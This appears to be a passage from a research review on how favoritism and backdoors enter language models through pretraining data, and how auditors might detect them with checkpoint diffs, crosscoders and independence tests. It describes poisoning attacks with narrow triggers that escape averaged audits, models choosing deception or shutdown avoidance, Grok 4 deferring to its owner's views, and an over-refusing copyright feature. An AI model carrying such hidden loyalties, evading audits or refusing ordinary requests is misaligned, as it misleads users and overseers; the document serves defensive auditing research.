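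A prompt counts as a success in these percentages if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. An agent that produced it in only 8 percent of single attempts would score about 93 percent if all prompts were equally easy. The percentages therefore can't be compared with the averages for company preferences, but the two trends with model size run in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Perhaps training on chat data also makes a model treat competing companies more evenly, while clean data contains nothing that would weaken the response to a trigger.

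Their results also show that diffing can point to the wrong training stage. The base models rarely produced the command because they had not yet learned the chat format in which the researchers tested them. Fine-tuning on clean data taught them the format, and the backdoor emerged. An auditor who knew the trigger and compared behavior before and after fine-tuning would see the backdoor appear during that stage and would naturally search the fine-tuning data, which contained no poison.

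### Dispositions and biases that begin in pretraining

A loyalty is a disposition to act in a certain way across many situations, which is more than a preference between two names or a fixed response to a trigger. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can acquire dispositions from text about how AI systems behave. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1 percent of the text was synthetic documents showing AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. For another, the same share showed them behaving badly. The third model's data had most discussion of AI filtered out, and the fourth model was trained on the ordinary data.

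The researchers then described situations to the models and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. On situations that the synthetic documents had covered, the base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% |
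| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% |

The documents about aligned AI also lowered the rate from 40 to 6 percent on questions for which the researchers had generated no documents. The model had therefore learned something more general than the right answers for particular scenarios. The documents about misaligned AI had no effect on those questions.

Some of this influence survived clean post-training. When the instructions asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action in 9 percent of cases, against 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary data. But the model trained on misaligned documents also chose it less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to correct. When they added misaligned documents only late in base training,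 they found lasting increases in misalignment. An auditor with a checkpoint from shortly before that stage could at least compare the model before and after the documents were added.

This is the best evidence so far that pretraining can shape a model's behavior as well as its knowledge. However, the models only chose between two written options in a single turn, post-training included no reinforcement learning, and the researchers trained each model only once. The disposition also concerned AI assistants in general and did not favor any principal.

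Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether biases that models already had came from pretraining or fine-tuning. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving different answers to the same choice depending on its wording. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times for each combination. The biases should be more alike among models with the same instruction data if they came from fine-tuning, and among models with the same base if they came from pretraining.

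The models grouped mainly by base model. On a scale from −1 to 1, where a higher score means that models resemble their own group more than the other, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. These groupings are weak, but the researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. The result does not isolate the effect of the pretraining data, because OLMo and T5 also have different architectures and because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights during fine-tuning to save compute.

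One test by Itzhak and colleagues measures how far a believable conclusion sways a model's judgment of whether an argument is valid. Both base models scored near zero, but after their usual fine-tuning OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When they swapped the instruction data, most models kept the direction of bias associated with their base. A diff of behavior before and after fine-tuning would therefore suggest that the bias arose in fine-tuning, although the base model largely determined its direction.

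Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They studied seven ways of leading a model from a correct answer to a wrong one, such as having the user suggest the wrong answer. In four of five model families, the base model gave in only 0.2 to 4 percent as often as its post-trained version. For Llama 3.1, the base model gave in 11 times and the post-trained version about 5,950 times. The base models' activations also carried only a weak signal of the bias, so the bias was not already fully formed before post-training.

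The exception was Qwen 2.5, whose base model gave in more often than the post-trained one. Its developers had used earlier post-trained models to filter and generate some of its pretraining data. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may explain the exception but could not test it. If they are right, tendencies from one model's post-training can pass through the next model's pretraining data into its reference checkpoint.

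The two sets of results could both be right if post-training brings out a bias whose direction depends partly on pretraining. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that it makes this susceptibility much stronger. They did not give different base models the same instruction data, so their comparison doesn't show how far the base model determines the final pattern. Itzhak and colleagues did that, but for a different set of biases.

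Neither experiment involved favoritism toward a named party. Giving in to a user's suggestion seems closely related to what assistant training rewards, whereas Graf and colleagues could measure a preference between two car makers before any post-training. The base model is usually a good reference for biases like those Gupta and colleagues studied, because most of the change happens during post-training, but it is a poor reference for a company preference planted during pretraining.

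### Whether pretraining can install a loyalty

A model that prefers Halden in comparisons may have learned only to associate the name with praise. A model loyal to Halden would also act for the company in situations that the planted text never described. It might leave a safety recall out of a news summary, or give bad advice to a rival's engineers. None of these experiments planted such a loyalty, so they do not directly answer Banerjee and Aarne's doubt that poisoned pretraining data could produce a sophisticated one.

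Several results support their doubt. Zhang and colleagues tried to plant compliance with harmful requests, but the model often became incoherent when the trigger appeared. This suggests that complicated behavior is harder to plant than a preference. Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AI had only a small effect, which did not extend to new questions or last through post-training.

Banerjee and Aarne say only that it is unclear whether such an attack could work, and other results also leave the question open. The documents about aligned AI produced a broad disposition that lasted, even though they mostly described how AI systems act. A model might acquire a loyalty in the same way, as part of what it learns an AI assistant is like. Hu and colleagues' backdoor led the model to take actions once post-training had taught it to use tools, so pretraining need not supply every part of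 the behavior. That fits the argument that pretraining might prepare a loyalty that later training completes.

The models were also small by current standards. A model that can barely plan can't show much loyalty, regardless of its training data, so the absence of goal-directed behavior in these experiments is weak evidence about frontier models.

The disagreement is about whether a disposition to serve one particular principal would spread to new situations, as the disposition toward aligned behavior did, and whether it would survive ordinary post-training. Researchers could test this by pretraining a capable model on planted text that favors a fictional principal, then giving that model and a clean control identical post-training. The test would have to cover situations unlike any in the planted text, including some where serving the principal harms the user.

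A model that merely associates one company with quality, without any goal of favoring it, could still do harm by shifting many purchases. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying kind of tampering, because evaluators can find it by asking enough questions. That is reasonable for a tilt of 19 points on a topic the evaluators thought to test. But to distinguish the 2.6-point tilt left in Graf and colleagues' largest model from chance, evaluators would have to ask the poisoned and clean models roughly 3,000 independent questions each.

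Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones survive in the finished model. Planting a harmless preference between two fictional brands in the same way would show how much favoritism lasts in a frontier model and how much of it a comparison with the base model misses.

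## Favoritism found in real training corpora and deployed models

Governments publish a lot of text that favors them, and much of it ends up in training data without anyone planting it there. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced such text from the web into training data and looked for its effects in the answers of commercial models. Their *Nature* article combines six studies, five on China and one comparing 37 countries. They acknowledge that no single study is conclusive, but argue that state media influence best explains the results of all six.

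### Chinese state media in training data

In the first study, researchers assembled two collections of news coordinated by the Chinese state, one of 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and another of 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. Of its 189 million Chinese-language documents, 3.1 million (1.64 percent) overlapped so heavily with the state articles that human readers generally suspected copying. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword.

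Waight and colleagues point out that this is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but that figure compares copies found anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in a similar way, the ratio was 12.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would leave most of this text in the data.

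Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorized the state's wording. The researchers gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text. Their training data therefore very probably included these phrases, perhaps from copies on ordinary websites. However, a model can memorize a phrase without its answers reflecting the view that the phrase expresses.

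### An experiment with additional pretraining

Only the third study changed the training data and measured the result, so it provides the causal evidence. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese, using up to 64,000 documents of one of three kinds: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or general Chinese web text that excluded both. They then trained every version on the same English instructions so it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model without the additional pretraining.

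After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favorable to the Chinese government almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. All three kinds of text made the answers more favorable, but scripted news had the strongest effect, so something about Chinese-language text in general explains part of the change and the state's scripts add to it. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web text answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

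The 80 percent figure is how often the answer became more favorable, not how much more favorable it became. The experiment probably overstates the effect in a commercial model, because the state articles came at the end of pretraining, and models tend to retain recent material better. The experiment shows that such text can cause favoritism, but not how much of a commercial model's favoritism the text has caused.

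The English instruction training evidently did not remove the favoritism, so a reference saved just before that stage would have shared it.

### How commercial models answer in different languages

A model draws more heavily on training text in the language of the question, so if state media has influenced commercial models, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated to hide each answer's original language. They chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

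The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more systems. The Chinese-language answer about China was the more favorable in 72.6 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet, and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. The pattern also held in the fifth study, which used questions that people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

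Because the researchers chose the language of each question, they can attribute the gap to language. Attributing it to state media takes a further inference, because Chinese writers may describe their country more warmly for reasons unrelated to state control, or post-training may have worked differently in the two languages.

The sixth study is purely correlational. It covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language, with about 134 questions per country. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favor its government compared with the answers in English. The pattern did not appear in answers about the United States and China in the same languages, so these languages don't produce warmer answers about every government. But countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and the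 comparison can't rule out all of those differences as explanations.

### The follow-up on newer models

The models it tested were out of date by the time the article appeared, so the researchers repeated several of the studies on models from early 2026. Messing, a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine gave more favorable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

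The follow-up excludes questions that a model refused to answer, which makes the models harder to compare. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions about other countries and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent.

Messing also reports that newer models have memorized far more state-media phrases. Some of that increase may come from changes in the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. A match anywhere in the answer counted, so longer answers had more chances to match.

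Comparing a model's answers across languages can understate favoritism that appears in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers were more pro-China than its English answers in only 59 percent of comparisons, because the English answers were already strongly pro-China. For the same reason, comparing two checkpoints that both contain an implant can miss it.

*Cross-Model Audit* found the tilt by comparing different models in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. At those odds, it would win about 98 percent of comparisons with an average competitor. But that average is taken over the nine models tested, so any tilt they all share would again cancel out.

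### State media in other languages

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured the amount of state media in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open training datasets. They matched web addresses against a database of state media outlets and extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages. They also reduced the database's seven ratings of outlet independence to two categories, independent (public broadcasters such as the BBC) and controlled (outlets such as Russia's RT).

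In their data, controlled outlets' share of English-language state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Their share of all pages rose only from about 0.14 to about 0.18 percent, because state media of both kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of the total. Controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose most sharply in 2024, when many independent outlets blocked the crawlers that collect training data. These figures apply each outlet's 2025 rating to every year. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent.

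State media makes up a much larger share of the data in some smaller languages:

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
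| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. For comparison, Graf and colleagues produced a tilt of about 19 points in their base models with a poison rate of 0.1 percent. Every document they planted favored a particular company, whereas state outlets also publish weather reports and football results, so the two kinds of text are not equivalent. Still, the amount of state text in these languages is large enough to matter.

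For Chinese, Li and colleagues found only 0.2 percent, compared with Waight and colleagues' 1.64 percent, probably mainly because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues also found copies elsewhere. The figures for the other languages may therefore also be too low.

Li and colleagues did not test how training on these articles changes a model, but they showed that models' answers about disputed territories shift toward a country's claims when the models can look up that country's state media. Unlike training, looking up articles would leave no trace in the weights.

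### Political positions in open models

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined policy positions, which are related to favoritism toward a party but not the same thing. They chose three open models whose training data does not overlap (Pythia, Falcon 2 and Olmo 3) and used language models to label samples of the English training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, with ratios between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1 in the base models' data. In Olmo 3's post-training data the ratios were 6.28 and 4.46 to 1, although a smaller share of those documents was political.

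The researchers then scored the data and the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. If S documents in a dataset support a policy and O oppose it, the dataset's score is

(S − O) / (S + O)

so 75 documents in favor and 25 against give 0.5. The models' scores came from 239 statements used by European voting-advice websites, each put to the model many times in different wordings. These are the correlations between the two sets of scores:

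| Model | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Pretraining | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3, base | Mid-training | 0.91 |
| Olmo 3, after supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning examples | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3, after preference training | Preference pairs | 0.93 |
| Falcon 2, base | Pretraining | 0.88 |
| Pythia, base | Pretraining | 0.66 |

Two of the three base models already had positions that matched their training data, and in Olmo 3 the match persisted through post-training. The correlation for Pythia was not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers.

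They stress that these results don't establish cause. Each correlation rests on only eight issues, and the pretraining datasets are so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model's positions would probably match another model's data about as well. Learning from the data is still the natural explanation for a base model's positions, because the model has had no other source of opinions.

Comparing the finished Olmo 3 with its base model might exaggerate what post-training added, because base models often answer inconsistently and fail to follow the question, which pulls their scores toward zero.

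### Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1

Two cases from 2025 resemble a planted loyalty, but each lacks part of it. In July, *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that xAI's new model often referred to Elon Musk's opinions on sensitive subjects. xAI, which Musk founded, confirmed the behavior within days. According to its statement, quoted by Willison (2025) and Fortune (2025), when someone asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI but was made by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company".

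The behavior is well established because xAI acknowledged it, but the claim that it was unintended rests on the company's word. xAI said that this was not the policy it wanted, changed the model's instructions and announced a fix to the underlying model. Changing the instructions alone does not change the weights, so the tendency could return under different instructions.

If xAI's account is right, Grok 4 favored Musk although nobody had planted a preference for him. The model could have learned from pretraining who runs xAI, and it learned from later training or its instructions that it was Grok. Neither fact looks like an order to follow Musk. This is similar to the situation described earlier, in which pretraining can prepare a loyalty that a harmless-looking later stage completes.

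The influence of Musk's views was also easy to spot because the model searched for them. A model that relied on its memory of those views would leave no such searches. Other developers' models may also favor their makers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems downplay their creators' controversies.

The other case is Pliny the Liberator's workaround for DeepSeek R1's safety rules. 0DIN, an AI security company, attributes it to a public code repository of such workarounds that entered the training data months before anyone noticed. This explanation is less well established than the Grok case because DeepSeek has not confirmed what it trained on. R1 might instead have learned about Pliny from ordinary articles and role-played accordingly. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the training data or a clean control. Even if 0DIN is right, the case would show only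 that outsiders can influence a deployed model through public data, since the text did not make the model favor any company or state.

### Intent and narrow triggers

Observing favoritism rarely reveals why it exists. Chinese officials scripted their news on purpose, but presumably to influence readers. Waight and colleagues believe the effect on language models has so far been unintentional. They write in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for the website Good Authority, that they have no evidence that governments have targeted models. If officials began publishing the same articles to influence models, even the training data might look no different.

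In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) considers it almost certain that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is meant to influence language models. There is less evidence that it has done so. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab could not test whether models had absorbed them, because the training data for the large base model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023.

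It could test older material. When given the opening of an RT article that repeated a false Kremlin claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, Meta's model reproduced the article almost word for word. The model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorizing them.

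Broad favoritism is also easier to observe than narrow favoritism. Waight and colleagues could ask hundreds of questions about governments because they knew which governments to ask about. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes a case that is much harder to find. DeepSeek R1 wrote secure code for a programming task, but its code had severe security flaws when the request mentioned that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet. An audit that asked for opinions about Tibet and tested programming separately would have missed this. The example doesn't show whether anyone intended the flaws or when in training the tendency arose.

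An average can easily hide such a tilt. Suppose a model favors Halden by 30 points, but only when the buyer is a hospital, and 1 percent of the test questions mention a hospital. The tilt then averages 0.3 points across the whole test. By a rough calculation, telling that apart from chance would take more than 100,000 questions, although a few dozen questions about hospitals would reveal the tilt.

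### What a reference can be clean of

A base model trained on web text is unlikely to be neutral. Ceron and colleagues consider complete political neutrality impossible, because giving every opinion equal room would mean making room for defenses of Nazism. A clean reference therefore can't mean a model without any tilt. It has to mean a model free of a specified favoritism, to within a stated margin:

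|F(R)| ≤ δ

F(R) is the reference's favoritism toward the party in question, and δ is the largest tilt the auditor will accept. The result depends on which parties count as comparable, which questions the auditor asks and in which languages. For example, an auditor might require that the reference's recommendations of Halden stay within 2 points of the average for its four rivals when giving buying advice in English and German. A model that leans toward some government could still pass this test and serve as the reference for an audit of Halden.

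Loyalty to a government is harder to test for, because ordinary training data already favors some governments. Suppose a typical base model favors a certain state by 10 points when asked in that state's language, and an attacker adds another 5. If the auditor requires a tilt near zero, ordinary base models fail along with the compromised one. If the auditor accepts the typical tilt, the extra 5 points may stand out, but a reference that passes can still have the 10 points that came from ordinary web text. Comparing a suspect model with that reference would miss the same 10 points in the suspect, so the auditor has to decide beforehand whether they matter.

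## Comparing the suspect with an independently trained model

A checkpoint comparison misses a pre-reference implant because the suspect inherited it from the reference. If another developer trained the reference from its own random weights, the suspect inherited nothing from it, and the reference may lack the implant. Call this unrelated model I and its favoritism c. The suspect's favoritism is a + b, as before, so the comparison gives

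F(S) − F(I) = a + b − c

The Halden model that was loyal from pretraining shows a difference of 0 from its own base model, but the full 30 points from an unrelated model that treats all five firms alike. If the unrelated model also happens to favor Halden by 30 points, the difference is 0 again. A nonzero difference also doesn't show which model is biased, since the suspect could be neutral and the reference biased against Halden.

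Independently trained models differ in much more than favoritism, so the auditor has many differences to sort through. Subtracting their weights is pointless because the same position has a different function in each network, and output diffing works only if both models split text into tokens the same way. An auditor can still compare written answers, but only on topics that someone thought to ask about. A crosscoder can search the models' internal states without a list of topics.

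### How a crosscoder compares unrelated models

Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The procedure has five steps:

1. Both models read the same text, half of it web pages and half chats, and the researchers record activations from a middle layer of each. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment program therefore extends the shorter piece until both cover the same characters, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. This worked for over 99 percent of 1,000 sample texts, and the researchers collected 100 million pairs.
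2. They train the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder described earlier, reserving 5 percent of its features for each model and leaving the other 90 percent shared. A concept that only Qwen represents therefore has a natural place to go.
3. Claude 4.1 Opus reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, describes what they have in common, and flags features that might relate to harmful behavior.
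4. The researchers steer the model, which means adding the feature's direction to its activations while it writes, or subtracting it. If the description is right, the answers should change accordingly.
5. To check that a feature really belongs to one model, they train a separate linear map between the two models' activations, without using the crosscoder. They carry the feature across with this map and steer the other model with the result. The feature gets the top exclusivity score of 5 if the two models then behave completely differently.

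The method also depends on the shared features meaning the same thing in both models. To test this, the researchers took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users and translated it into Qwen's activations using the ten most similar shared features. Qwen began to flatter users in much the same way.

### What the comparisons found

One of Qwen's own features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It wrote something close to propaganda when the researchers added the feature, and answered more truthfully when they subtracted it. Narrower features covered Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and the claim that China's foreign loans are a "debt trap".

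Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Adding it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority, but subtracting it had no clear effect. When the researchers steered both models on 30 prompts, each of the two main political features strongly affected its own model and barely affected the other. Each feature was also specific to one country, so the steered models brought up the Chinese Communist Party or American greatness even on prompts about other countries.

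In GPT-OSS-20B, the crosscoder found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When the feature was amplified too much, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When it was subtracted, the model stopped refusing but mostly made up the text users asked for. The researchers expected to find political features because of earlier work, but they hadn't known about this one, so it is better evidence than the political features that the method can reveal something nobody was looking for.

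DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B also had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Jiralerspong and Bricken count this as a replication, but DeepSeek built that model on a Qwen model, as its name indicates, so the two findings may have the same origin. An auditor who compared these two models with each other could easily have missed the feature.

The researchers trained the Llama–Qwen crosscoder three times from different random starts. The broad feature for Communist Party alignment appeared every time, but American exceptionalism and the narrower Chinese topics each appeared in only two of the three runs. Crosscoders that reserved 1 or 3 percent of features for each model found both main political features but missed some of the narrower ones. An auditor should therefore train several crosscoders before concluding that a feature is absent. Training each one took about a day on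 a single data-center GPU, after another day on three GPUs to collect the activations.

Most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening, then following up with steering and other tests. Steering shows that a feature can slant a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how slanted those answers are without steering, so the auditor would still need to measure F. A feature assigned only to Qwen may also stand for something that Llama represents in a different way.

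They make no claim about where the features came from. Qwen's features could come from Chinese web text, deliberate post-training or both. An auditor could investigate this by comparing the suspect with the unrelated model to find the bias, then measuring that bias in the suspect's earlier checkpoints to see when it arose.

It is also unclear whether a crosscoder would find a secret loyalty. The political features resemble a broad political bias more than a loyalty with a narrow trigger. A loyalty to Halden that appears only when a hospital is buying might hardly be active in the text run through the two models, and the crosscoder would then be unlikely to learn a feature for it.

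### Sources that developers share

Two developers can start from different random weights and still train on much of the same text. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the data collection used to train Olmo 3, and all of the documents in FineWeb and in DCLM, another widely used dataset. They estimate from simulations that an attacker posting in public comment sections could get text into about 0.13 percent of Common Crawl's documents. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, and the same comments could reach every developer who uses the crawl. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived rewriting. Developers may also train on text generated by the same teacher models, and that text can pass on a teacher's traits.

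There is good evidence that models from different developers make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has disclosed a connection. More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Both papers measured errors of fact and judgment, so their results only suggest that favoritism may also be correlated across models.

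A common source limits how much an additional reference can help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that text in a common web crawl has a 5 percent chance of tilting every model toward Halden. Otherwise, each developer has a separate 5 percent chance of introducing the tilt through its own data or staff. Any one model is then tilted with a probability of

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%

If the suspect is tilted, the comparison misses it when all the references are tilted as well. The last column shows what would happen if each model had the same 9.75 percent chance but no common source:

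| Number of references | Chance of a miss, common source | Chance of a miss, no common source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.7% | 9.75% |
| 2 | 51.4% | 0.95% |
| 3 | 51.3% | 0.09% |

A second reference cuts the chance of a miss to about a tenth if the suspect and the references have no common source of tilt. It hardly helps if they do, because about half of tilted suspects then got their tilt from text that also tilted every reference.

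Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models share an error. If each model has the fault with probability p, and the correlation between their faults is ρ, the chance that the reference shares the suspect's fault works out as

p + ρ(1 − p)

In the invented example, ρ is about 0.49. Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation for 15 open models that judged whether claims were true, reading each model's verdict from its activations. With one method of reading the activations, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If favoritism were correlated to the same degree and p were still 9.75 percent, the chance of a miss with one reference would be 42 percent if the reference came from the suspect's family and 33 percent if it came from another. Choosing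 a model from another family helped even less in their own data, where the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with that method and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

Whether an independently trained model is a good reference depends on how the favoritism got into the suspect. An employee who tampers with one company's training data can't easily reach a rival's, so the rival's model is a good reference for detecting such tampering, unless the rival trains on text from the compromised model. The rival's model is a poor reference for favoritism that comes from the open web. Web text may explain the tilt shared by all nine models in the follow-up to Waight and colleagues' work.

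### Testing whether two models are related

A model's published history may be incomplete or false, so an auditor may want to check that the reference doesn't descend from the suspect or from one of its ancestors. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) does this using the models' weights. The order of the thousands of hidden units in each layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's output. The random starting weights influence which unit learns which function, and later fine-tuning largely preserves this arrangement.

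The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using each unit only once. In related models, each unit tends to pair with the unit that has the same index, while in unrelated models the pairing looks random. The test then computes a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well by chance.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. The developers of one related model had copied Llama 2's weights and then trained the model on 750 billion more tokens. Comparing outputs was less reliable, since the predictions of CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models did.

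Someone could hide a model's ancestry from this test by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's behavior. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another version that first aligns the units. It still worked after the units were shuffled or individual layers were retrained, and it works across architectures, but its p-values are no longer exact.

The main limitation here is the definition of independence. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset, with different starting weights and a different order of examples, and the tests correctly, by that definition, found no relation. Passing the tests rules out inherited weights, but any favoritism in the shared dataset would probably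 be in both models.

If the auditor can't get one model's weights, some tests need only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether two models' outputs are more alike than chance would explain. It reports over 90 percent precision and 80 percent recall, which means it misses one related pair in five. *Stemma* (2026) builds its test questions from the token scores of the possible parent and needs only text from the other model, but it assumes that nobody has adapted that model to evade the test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on later training examples weakening the influence of earlier ones. A descendant's text should therefore reflect the order in which its ancestor saw the data, and the auditor must know that order to run the test.

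Developers would mostly use these tests to prove that someone copied their model. An auditor who wants an independent reference needs to show that it is unrelated to the suspect, and failing to find a relation is weaker evidence than finding one.

### The precedent of the corrupted compiler

Software engineers have faced a similar problem with compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a C compiler that he had altered in two ways. When it compiled the login program, it added a backdoor that let him in. When it compiled a new copy of itself, it added both alterations to the copy. He could then delete them from the source code. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler would still produce another altered compiler.

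An older version of the same compiler is a weak check, because it may carry the same alterations. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, uses an unrelated compiler instead. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, the method works as follows:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. The resulting program should do what the source specifies, although its machine code will differ from the suspect's.
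2. Use that program to compile the same source code again. Two compilers that follow the same source should turn the same input into the same output, so the machine code should now match the suspect's.
3. Compare the result with the suspect, bit for bit. If they are identical, the suspect matches its source. If the suspect contains a hidden alteration, they differ.

The unrelated compiler can have faults, as long as it has no hidden alteration that would affect this compilation. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to escape detection.

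Wheeler demonstrated this on GCC, a large and widely used compiler, with Intel's compiler as the check. The results didn't match at first because GCC's build process had copied one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, which took a long time to discover. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove an attack. Even when the results match, the source itself could be harmful, so someone still has to read it.

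Much of this applies to models. A reference with a separate history is a better check than an earlier version of the suspect, and an attacker has more to corrupt with each additional independent check. Developers can also use a model to write or filter training data for its successor, so a model, like a compiler, can help make the next version. To test whether the model passed on favoritism, a developer could repeat the training with an unrelated model doing the same job and compare the two results. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes a closer parallel, in which poisoned benchmarks can contaminate coding agents that modify themselves.

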